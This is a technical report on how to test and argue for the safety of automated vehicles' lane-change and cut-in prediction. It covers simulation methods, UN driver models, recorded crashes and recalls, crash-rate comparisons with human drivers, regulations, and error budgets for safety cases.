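Here *z* depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Estimating a one-in-a-million crash probability to within 10% takes about 380 million runs, because the precision depends on the number of simulated crashes, and 10% precision requires about 380.

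Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, reduced this number with importance sampling, which simulates dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Their method has four steps:

1. **Collect cut-ins.** Ninety-eight cars with cameras recorded 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The researchers kept the roughly 174,000 in which the vehicle moving over was slower than the car behind it.
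2. **Fit distributions.** They took the speed of the vehicle cutting in directly from the recordings. They fitted a Pareto distribution to the inverse of the gap and an exponential distribution to the inverse of the time to collision (TTC). Using inverses puts the most dangerous cut-ins in the tail of each curve. The closing speed is the gap divided by the TTC.
3. **Oversample the dangerous cut-ins.** A search program simulated a batch of cut-ins, found those that ended in a crash and shifted the distributions towards them. It repeated this over several rounds with 500 cut-ins in each.
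4. **Reweight the results.** Each crash counts in proportion to how likely its cut-in is in real traffic compared with the test.

The estimate from *n* simulated cut-ins is:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) / f\*(xᵢ)

Each xᵢ is one cut-in, described by its speed, gap and TTC. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't, f is the distribution fitted to real traffic, and f\* is the altered distribution used for the test. Suppose a certain kind of cut-in makes up 1 in 100,000 cut-ins on the road but 1 in 100 in the test. Each crash it causes then counts as 0.001 of a crash. If 10,000 tests include 100 of these cut-ins and all of them end in a crash, they add 100 × 0.001 / 10,000 to the estimate, or 1 in 100,000, which matches how often they happen on the road.

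The researchers tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and an automatic emergency braking system modelled on a 2011 Volvo's. They stopped running simulations once the estimate was within 20% at 80% confidence, a looser standard than the one in the 380-million-run example. A "conflict" here means the car came within about 9 m of the rear of the vehicle cutting in.

| Event | Ordinary driving needed | Simulated driving needed | Speed-up |
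|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of the speed-up. For conflicts, it reduced the number of simulated cut-ins from about 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from leaving out the driving between cut-ins, which averaged 7.6 miles. Any simulation of cut-ins alone saves that distance. Importance sampling probably contributes much more for crashes, because it works best for rare events.

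### If the fitted tails are wrong

Reweighting gives the crash rate for the fitted distribution. If that distribution has too few very dangerous cut-ins, the estimated rate will be too low, and more simulation will make it more precise without correcting the error.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues found that exponential and Pareto curves fitted the inverse TTC almost equally well, and they chose the exponential because it was simpler. The invented example below shows how much that choice can matter. In it, both curves have an average inverse TTC of 0.05 per second, and the Pareto curve has a slightly heavier tail (shape parameter 0.1).

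| Share of cut-ins with a TTC below | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 13.5% | 13.4% |
| 3 s | 0.13% | 0.39% |
| 1.5 s | 1.6 per million | 113 per million |

The two curves nearly agree on ordinary cut-ins but differ by a factor of 70 on the most dangerous ones. Recordings contain few cases that could show which is right. The distances in the study imply that the simulated car crashed in about seven of every million cut-ins, so only about one of the 174,000 recorded cut-ins would have caused a crash. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the shape of the fitted curve where data are sparse.

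The researchers checked their method against plain simulation, and the two estimates converged. This confirms the reweighting, but because both simulations drew cut-ins from the same fitted distributions, it doesn't show whether the tails of those distributions are accurate. The model also assumes that the vehicle cutting in keeps a constant speed, so it cannot brake after moving over or abandon the lane change when the gap closes. The recordings come from local roads as well as highways, so the result is not a highway crash rate.

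The altered distribution also has to include every possible cut-in. If it gives a dangerous combination of speed and gap zero probability, the estimate omits crashes from that combination. In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) therefore reserve a small share of tests for cut-ins outside the set they consider critical.

Researchers have to choose the dangerous cut-ins with a stand-in model of the car, which may have different weaknesses from the car they are testing. If it does, the estimate is still right on average but needs more tests. The estimate can also appear to settle too early, because crashes in rarely tested cut-ins have large weights and may not have occurred yet. To address this, Feng and colleagues update the stand-in after each test of the real system. In their cut-in example, this made the evaluation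 roughly 10 to 100 times faster than using a fixed set of tests.

### The cut-in test in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets the approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on a highway without the driver's continuous control. The original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes made by the system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

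The regulation requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The copy of its text at Lexploria, a legal database, includes two conditions for a cut-in. The vehicle cutting in must hold a steady speed below that of the automated car, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The rule also sets a minimum TTC that depends on speed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) describes the rule using a model of a car that reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 15 m/s, this car needs a TTC of at least 1.6 seconds to avoid a collision.

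Outside these conditions, the system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The regulation gives two mathematical models of such a driver as guidance. Engineers can simulate the same cut-in with the automated system and with a driver model, and they treat a collision as preventable if the driver model avoids it. The approval process also includes cut-ins on a test track, where the testing body chooses the speeds and distances.

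Both models respond only by braking, but they start for different reasons:

- **Model 1** starts to react when the other vehicle is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds, and brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds. Its braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² in 0.6 seconds.
- **Model 2** projects the paths of both vehicles and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² for a mild threat and up to 6 m/s² for a serious one.

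Model 1's fixed delay makes it slow to respond to fast lane changes. In the earlier example of a smooth five-second lane change, it would start braking about 0.3 seconds before the centre of the other car crosses the line. If the same lane change took three seconds, it would start braking about 0.3 seconds after.

### Checking the driver models against real drivers

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded in the United States. The events come from SHRP2, a study that monitored the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each event, a slower vehicle moved abruptly into a driver's lane and the driver had to brake.

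The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements from video. They then removed the driver's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until one of the models triggered braking and took over. The vehicle cutting in followed its recorded path throughout. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the driver | 7 | 28 |
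| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

Model 1 crashed in three situations where the human drivers had not, all involving a vehicle that moved sideways quickly. Most drivers braked earlier than Model 1 does. In 63% of the events, the drivers began braking while the other vehicle was still entirely in its own lane, compared with 35% for Model 1 and 71% for Model 2.

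Model 2 avoided every crash, but partly by responding to very small movements. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the driver did, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues cite an earlier study of highD in which Model 2 often braked for vehicles that never left their lane. Model 2 therefore makes the same error as a lane-change predictor that treats ordinary drift as the start of a manoeuvre.

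When deciding whether to approve a system, regulators who rely on Model 1 may classify a crash as unpreventable when an ordinary driver would have avoided it. If they rely on Model 2, they may require the system to avoid crashes that no human could, because the model slows down for early drifts that a careful driver would ignore.

The sample is too small to estimate crash rates precisely. Three crashes in the 24 events that required a response is a rate of 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 32%. Model 2 had no crashes, but its true crash rate in such events could still be as high as 12%. The sample also excludes events in which the driver steered away or was distracted, and drivers had survived nearly all the events in the pool. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers think the group probably drove no more safely than average. A model of a careful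 driver should therefore have done at least as well as these drivers did.

### Reducing a cut-in to a few numbers

Simulations usually describe a cut-in with a few parameters, such as the two vehicles' speeds, the gap between them and the sideways speed. Zhao, Lam and colleagues needed such a description to fit their distributions. This simplification can change whether the tested car crashes.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s when another car moves in 15 m ahead at 25 m/s. The following car starts braking at 6 m/s² after one second. If the lead car keeps its speed, the following car closes about 7 m of the gap and avoids a collision. If the lead car slows down at 3 m/s² throughout, the following car would need about 17 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the lead car. A description that assumes the lead car's speed is constant would treat these two cut-ins as identical.

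De Gelder and Op den Camp measured this effect with highD. They found 2,992 cut-ins and kept the 362 in which the vehicle changing lanes was clearly slower and less than two seconds ahead. None had led to a collision, so they simulated each one with ten starting gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2. They did this for four driver models, first with the recorded movements and then with simplified ones.

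| Driver model | Collisions in 3,620 runs with recorded movements |
|---|---|
| Model of the regulation's minimum TTC rule | 349 |
| Regulation's Model 1 | 538 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules | 266 |
| Regulation's Model 2 | 387 |

The highest count is twice the lowest, although all four models are meant to represent a skilled and attentive driver. The totals include cases where the other vehicle hit the car from the side, and the shortest gaps were too small for any driver to avoid a collision.

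The researchers then counted how often the simplified cut-ins gave the same result as the recorded ones. The regulation's description, which assumes constant speeds, matched the recorded results less often than one that also included the average acceleration of the vehicle cutting in. Treating the lane change as instantaneous generally made the agreement much worse, because the tested car had less time to react and failed tests it would otherwise have passed. The best descriptions generally used four or five numbers that a statistical method extracted from the movements. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend amending the regulation so that anyone who uses a simplified description must justify it.

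Real recordings can also contain too few cut-ins that match a system's operating conditions. Tenbrock and colleagues built their scenarios for the regulation's original limit of 60 km/h, but most vehicles in highD travel at 100 to 130 km/h. Even after they allowed speeds up to 70 km/h, only 136 cut-ins remained, of which eight began less than 5 m ahead. They also extracted 38 cases of a leading vehicle braking, the hardest at 3.3 m/s², well below the 6 m/s² in the regulation's test. The regulation has allowed higher speeds since 2022, which makes many more of the highD cut-ins usable.

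The simulated lane changes follow a smooth symmetrical curve, which tended to be slightly less aggressive than the real movement. The simulated sideways position differed from the real one by 0.40 m on average, more than the 0.375 m at which Model 1 begins to react. In the five-second lane change above, an error that large early on would shift the model's response by about half a second, which is as long as its median delay behind real drivers.

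Karunakaran and colleagues reduced such errors by describing the path at four points instead of two: the start and end of the scenario and the start and end of the lane change. In the examples they plot, the simulated vehicle matched the real one more closely, especially in its timing. But their description of a cut-in has 18 parameters, while Tenbrock and colleagues used nine. If each parameter can take ten values, 18 parameters give a billion billion combinations, compared with 1,000 for three parameters. Importance sampling requires a reliable distribution over all these combinations, including the rare dangerous ones, and even 400,000 recorded lane changes would cover very few of the combinations.

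## The record of automated vehicles on public roads

Automated vehicles on public roads meet real drivers, so their crashes can be used to check the simulations. In three cases, a company attributed a crash to a wrong prediction of another vehicle's movement. All three crashes happened on city streets.

### Three crashes that followed a wrong prediction

The earliest case involved a car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. On 14 February 2016, on El Camino Real, a boulevard in Mountain View, California, the car prepared to turn right by moving to the right-hand edge of a lane wide enough for two lines of traffic. It stopped because sandbags near a storm drain blocked its path. After waiting for some vehicles to pass, it moved back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of a bus travelling at 15 mph.

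According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to yield. The engineers then simulated the incident and thousands of variations, and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

The second crash, on 23 March 2023, involved a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023) places it on Haight Street in San Francisco. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), an articulated bus pulled out of a stop into the car's lane. The car at first detected both halves of the bus, but the rear half then blocked its view of the front half. The software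 still treated the hidden front half as moving forward and predicted that the rear half would follow it. When the bus slowed down, the car braked too late and ran into the back of it. A software release on 12 January had introduced the fault, and Cruise installed a fix on all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash.

The bus had made something close to a cut-in, which a model that only classified lane changes could have predicted correctly. The error was in predicting what the bus would do next. Simulations in which the vehicle cutting in keeps a constant speed also leave out the possibility that it will change speed afterward.

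The third case was a pair of collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck driving in the shared center turn lane was towing a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the adjacent travel lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that travel lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car was carrying passengers, and nobody was hurt.

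Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a persistent mismatch between the orientations of the truck and the pickup. The company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), covers 444 vehicles, which Waymo updated between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. Neither account specifies the path that the software expected the pickup to take.

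As the second Phoenix collision shows, cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, more than human drivers do. A fleet's crashes are therefore not independent events. A towed pickup and a half-hidden articulated bus are unlikely to appear often in a lane-change data set, so a high test score is little evidence of how a model would handle them.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

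Three crashes can show how predictions fail but not how often. Two larger analyses compare the overall crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers.

| | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | Over 270 million |
| Crashes counted | Those a person would normally report to the police | Those with a reported injury |
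| Rate compared with human drivers | 68% lower | 82% lower |
| Freeways | None | Not in the human benchmark |

The first study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Companies have had to report far smaller incidents than human drivers do, which was the main difficulty in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage, so the crash rates cover Waymo alone.

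Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes without a driver on board, or about 1.3 per million miles, compared with about 4.1 for human drivers in the same areas. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 60% to 76%, which does not account for errors in judging the descriptions. People fail to report about half of all crashes, so the study may understate the difference.

The results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance. If the advantage differs this much between cities, it may also differ on freeways.

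The study contains no evidence about freeways, because Waymo did not operate driverless cars on them during those years. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Waymo's own analysis covers five metropolitan areas and more than five times the distance. The company calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same miles, an 82% reduction. This implies roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused. Some of the difference may be because robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are in the car to be injured.

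Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, excluding freeways from the human figures, so the 82% does not measure freeway safety. If some of the 270 million miles were on freeways, the comparison would also set Waymo's freeway driving against human crash rates from surface streets.

### California's restriction on freeway driving

By 2026, Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating cars without a driver on the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway trips everywhere else.

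The restriction concerned construction closures, not the prediction of lane changes. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, after similar incidents in May. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety".

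Waymo's recalls had similar causes. One in June came after cars drove past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Two more in November covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) attributes them to vehicles driving into closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

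These events show that a crash rate can miss a serious hazard. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no collisions or injuries. They would have added nothing to the company's crash total, although the state considered them dangerous enough to stop Waymo's freeway service. The incidents are not evidence of how well the cars predict cut-ins at highway speed.

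### What a record without crashes can prove

Suppose a car handles *n* cut-ins without a collision. If each one has the same probability *p* of ending in a collision, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 cut-ins without a collision, and as high as 1 in 10,000 after 30,000 such cut-ins.

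Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance an automated fleet would have to cover without a death to show that its rate was no higher is:

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles, without a death, required to set an upper limit on the death rate. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

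Waymo's fleet has made the first of these distances practical. It added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months and 8.8 billion miles in 44 years.

Waymo's total of just over 270 million miles is close to RAND's figure, but RAND's calculation applies only to a record without deaths. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Up to March 2026, it implies about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. This is strong evidence of a lower rate of serious crashes on city streets. It took far fewer than 8.8 billion miles to gather because serious injuries are much more common than deaths and the difference between Waymo and human drivers was large.

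The same rule gives a rough target for lane changes on highways. Li, Shahane and colleagues report highway crash rates for Virginia and California. If 9% of crashes involve a lane change, and each of those crashes involves two vehicles, a human-driven car is in a lane-change crash about 0.4 times per million miles in Virginia and 0.9 times in California. An automated fleet would have to drive about 8 million highway miles without a lane-change crash to show that it was no worse than Virginia's drivers, or about 3 million for California's. The required distances are probably longer, since 9% is an upper limit.

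The rule also assumes that the vehicle stays the same. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that nothing like the bus collision had happened in more than a million driverless miles, according to IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Recalls Self-Driving Taxis, Updates Software After Crash*. A million miles without such a crash would normally imply a rate of at most about three per million miles. But the faulty software had been in use for only ten weeks, so earlier miles were no evidence about the fault. Every substantial change to a predictor raises the question of how much of the earlier record still applies.

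### Why a good record does not reveal how good the predictor is

A cut-in usually leads to a collision only if the automated car predicts badly and fails to brake or steer away in time, and the other driver also fails to correct the situation. In the invented example below, two automated cars each meet 100,000 cut-ins that require a response.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted too late | 1,000 | 10,000 |
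| Late predictions that end in a crash | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Crashes | 2 | 2 |

Car B's predictor is late ten times as often, but the car keeps longer gaps and brakes sooner, so the two cars have the same crash record. On a busy freeway, car B would have less room to recover. If one late prediction in 500 ended in a crash there, it would have 20 crashes with the same predictor. A more cautious planner also made up for worse predictions in simulations by Bouzidi and colleagues.

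Overall totals also give little weight to lane-change crashes. In Waymo's injury-crash figures up to March 2026, the closest type is a lateral collision between vehicles. Waymo had 11 of these, compared with 57 expected for human drivers. The reduction is encouraging, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 90%. But those 57 are a small part of the roughly 860 injury crashes of all types expected for human drivers, which include 340 between vehicles at intersections. If Waymo had been no better than human drivers at avoiding lateral collisions, its overall reduction in injury crashes would have been about 77% instead of 82%.

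Even the lateral figure doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. It covers surface streets and includes collisions in which another driver hit a Waymo car that could not have avoided the crash. A car could also reduce lateral collisions without better prediction, by changing lanes less often or staying out of other drivers' blind spots.

False alarms are even harder to detect in crash data, because needless braking only occasionally leads to a rear-end collision. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, so any needless braking had not pushed that rate above the human level. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Needless braking could explain part of the gap between the two reductions, but so could the fact that a car has less control over the driver behind it than over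 its own distance from the car ahead.

A company can measure the predictor's accuracy more directly by using its driving logs to compare each prediction with what the other vehicle did next. This comparison includes the many wrong predictions that end harmlessly as well as the few that end in a crash, and the company could make it part of monitoring vehicles in service.

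## What a safety argument for these predictions would have to show

A manufacturer can count its predictor's mistakes from driving logs, but whether they are rare enough depends on what the vehicle does with the predictions. Regulators increasingly expect manufacturers to answer this question with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

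### What the rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and show that their test methods, including simulations, are credible. They must also show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report its performance on the road. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human.

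The forum adopted two texts because its members belong to two treaties. Document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139 is a Global Technical Regulation (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this type of regulation as a non-binding template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process for incorporating the regulation or tells the UN why it cannot.

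The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, will bind the countries that apply it, probably including the EU members, Japan and South Korea. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect if more than a fifth of them object.

Neither text limits how often a predictor may be wrong. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft technical regulation, found no objective, quantitative requirements, only general ones, such as that the vehicle's driving must not cause a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers also choose how to define the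 "competent and careful" driver they have to match. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says they should explain their approach and does not presume that any one approach is better than the others.

A European Commission rule, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), comes closer to setting a number. It covers fully automated vehicles that serve a fixed area or route, as well as automated valet parking. A footnote suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. The figure is only indicative, and it covers deaths from every cause in the whole vehicle's driving, so it doesn't set a limit on how many lane changes a predictor may miss.

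Engineers also work to several industry standards.

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults, such as a failed chip or a software bug |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, or that people misuse |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The safety of AI components in road vehicles, including their training data |
| UL 4600 | What the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover |
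| IEEE 2846 | The assumptions a vehicle makes about how other road users may move |

None of these standards sets a maximum error rate for a predictor. IEEE 2846, for instance, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model needs, such as how hard another car might brake, but leaves the manufacturer to choose the values.

ISO 21448 is the most relevant standard, because a predictor that misses a lane change usually has not malfunctioned. Under the standard (ISO, 2022), manufacturers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that expose a weakness in a sensor or a planning algorithm. The pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards in Phoenix was one such condition. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that a component can cause hazards without malfunctioning even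 if it has the lowest ISO 26262 rating, one that requires only ordinary quality management.

### Passing a neighbour that may pull out

A safety case has to address a specific use of the predictions. For example, suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s in the left lane and approaching a vehicle in the right lane, which is travelling at 20 m/s and catching up with a truck. The cautious response would be to slow down and stay back until the other vehicle had either pulled out or settled behind the truck. Instead, the automated car predicts that the vehicle will stay in its lane and continues at 30 m/s.

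If the neighbour pulls out after all, the car has to lose 10 m/s before it reaches the neighbour's rear bumper. The European rule assumes braking at 6 m/s² after an effective delay of about 0.25 seconds. On those assumptions, the car needs a gap of:

10 × 0.25 + 10² / (2 × 6) ≈ 10.8 m

Until the gap shrinks to 10.8 m, the car can still avoid a collision by braking hard if the prediction is wrong. After that it can't, and it needs another 2.1 seconds to get completely past if both vehicles are 5 m long. During that time, its safety depends on the prediction being correct, unless one of the vehicles can steer away.

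Lane changes are hard to detect that early. In the smooth five-second lane change used in earlier examples, the two vehicles would touch at about the moment the neighbour's centre crosses the line. At 2.1 seconds before that moment, the neighbour has moved only 6 cm sideways, which is well within ordinary drift. Its sideways speed of 0.3 m/s is a better clue, but the Transformer that De Cristofaro and colleagues tested began to miss lane changes when it had to predict them two to three seconds before the crossing.

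The central claim of the safety case might be that when the car passes a neighbouring vehicle because it expects that vehicle to stay in lane, the vehicle pulls out so rarely that the resulting collisions stay below a stated target. The claim would be limited to the roads and conditions the car is designed for, called its operational design domain, because evidence from one setting may not apply in another, as the tests in Germany and Hong Kong suggest.

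The share of "stay" predictions that are correct cannot support a safety claim, because lane changes are too rare to affect that share much. The manufacturer has to count how many of the dangerous cut-ins the predictor missed.

### Predictions that only add caution

A car can also use predictions only to become more cautious. It always keeps enough room for an unpredicted cut-in, and it slows down earlier when it predicts one. If the predictor misses a cut-in, the car is no worse off than without a predictor. This also helps the car meet the European rule, which requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles cutting in.

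The main hazard is then needless braking. Suppose one needless hard stop in a million leads to a rear-end collision, and the manufacturer wants no more than one such collision per 10 million hours. The car may then brake hard needlessly only once every 10 hours. A predictor with a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 36 false-positive seconds an hour for each nearby vehicle it tracks, hundreds of times too many. The car could respond to most predictions by easing off the accelerator, and brake hard only when a vehicle is visibly moving over.

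A predictor added to make the car more cautious can gradually lead to smaller safety margins. Engineers may notice that it catches most cut-ins and shorten the standard gap to make the ride quicker. A missed cut-in then becomes dangerous, even though the predictor hasn't changed. The manufacturer can check for this by rerunning the simulated cut-ins with the predictor off. If the collision rate rises above the target, the car depends on the predictions for its safety, and the safety case has to reflect that.

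### Five hazards and how to test for them

| Hazard | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missed lane change | The car passes and the neighbour pulls out | Count unpredicted cut-ins in continuous recordings from new sites |
| Late prediction | The warning comes when braking can no longer help | Measure the time left before the last braking point, including computing time |
| Wrong side | The car expects the neighbour to move away, but it moves closer | Report left–right confusions separately, especially near ramps |
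| False alarm | The car brakes for a neighbour that stays in lane | Count false alarms per hour and simulate the car behind |
| Overconfidence | The car treats a 2% chance of a lane change as 0.01% | Compare stated probabilities with outcomes for the predictions the car would act on |

An average lead time gives little information about late predictions, and the dangerous predictions are those with lead times far below the average. The time a model takes to compute a prediction also matters. Abouras and Elias's model took one second, and in the passing example the car would close another 10 m in that time, so the prediction would have to use data from when the gap was at least 20.8 m.

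Confusing left with right can be worse than missing a lane change. If a car's model wrongly predicts that a neighbouring car will leave at an exit, the car may speed up into a gap that does not open. Abouras and Elias's network confused left with right far more often near ramps, so a test on straight road would miss most of these errors.

Overconfidence matters most at the very low probabilities on which the car bases its decision to pass. The best-calibrated model of Kılınç and colleagues had an average calibration error of about 2.2 percentage points on its own test. A car that passes only when the predicted chance of a lane change is below 0.1% needs a much smaller error at those low probabilities, which an average over all predictions can't measure. To support the 0.1% figure, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 such predictions in a row with no lane change, which is feasible because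 a car on a busy highway passes many others. The manufacturer should also break the results down by site, weather and traffic density, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the results are combined.

All five tests need to include unusual vehicles and manoeuvres as well as ordinary ones. The European rule requires critical test scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable values, which shouldn't be limited to those already in databases. For lane changes, that could mean faster sideways movements than any in highD, or a trailer that hides the turn signals of the car towing it.

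### An error budget

An error budget sets the predictor's maximum allowable error rate by working back from an acceptable collision rate. All figures below are illustrative.

The target is one collision of this type per 10 million hours. A dangerous cut-in, one that would end in a collision if the car neither predicted it nor made an emergency manoeuvre, occurs once per 100 hours. At most one dangerous cut-in in 100,000 may therefore end in a collision. The car also has a fallback, such as automatic emergency braking, that fails once in every 1,000 cut-ins the predictor misses. The predictor may then miss:

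(1 / 100,000) / (1 / 1,000) = 1 / 100, or 1% of dangerous cut-ins

To show with 95% confidence that the model misses at most about 1% of dangerous cut-ins, the manufacturer needs about 300 of them without a miss, by the rule of three. If one occurs every 100 hours, that takes 30,000 hours of driving. The requirement grows quickly if the fallback is less reliable than assumed.

| Fallback | Misses allowed | Cut-ins needed without a miss | Hours of driving |
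|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, fails 1 time in 1,000 | 1% | 300 | 30,000 |
| As above, but also fails in 5% of misses because of a shared cause | 0.02% | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| No credit | 0.001% | 300,000 | 30 million |

The manufacturer could collect 30,000 hours by running the predictor silently in 100 cars that people drive for 300 hours each. Driving 30 million hours at 60 mph would cover 1.8 billion miles, which would take Waymo's fleet about nine years at its recent pace.

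Even the 1% limit is hard to meet. The best filtered model of Kılınç and colleagues missed about 7% of lane changes within four seconds, though their test didn't separate out dangerous ones. A predictor that missed only 0.5% of cut-ins, half the limit, would still have just a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 300 cut-ins without a miss. Allowing one miss would raise that chance, but the test would then need about 474 cut-ins.

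The budget also depends heavily on the target. The target's figure looks like the one in the European rule, but it is much stricter because it counts collisions of a single type instead of deaths from every cause. By the earlier estimate of 0.4 lane-change crashes per million miles, drivers in Virginia have about one such crash per 42,000 hours at 60 mph. If the car only had to match them, a predictor with no fallback could miss about 0.24% of dangerous cut-ins, and the test would take roughly 125,000 hours. The manufacturer therefore has to justify the target before relying on the rest of the calculation.

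The estimate of one dangerous cut-in per 100 hours needs its own evidence, because the rate depends on how the car drives. A car that passes more often, or at a higher closing speed, meets more dangerous cut-ins. Recordings from human-driven cars could give the wrong rate for an automated car that keeps smaller margins.

### When the fallback fails with the predictor

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the fallback's failure rate is still 1 in 1,000 in the cases the predictor misses. That can't be true in the passing example, because the car relies on the prediction and lets the gap fall below 10.8 m, where braking at 6 m/s² can no longer prevent the collision, however well the emergency system works. A manufacturer that wants to count emergency braking in its safety argument has to let the car rely on predictions only where braking would still be enough, which removes much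 of the benefit of passing.

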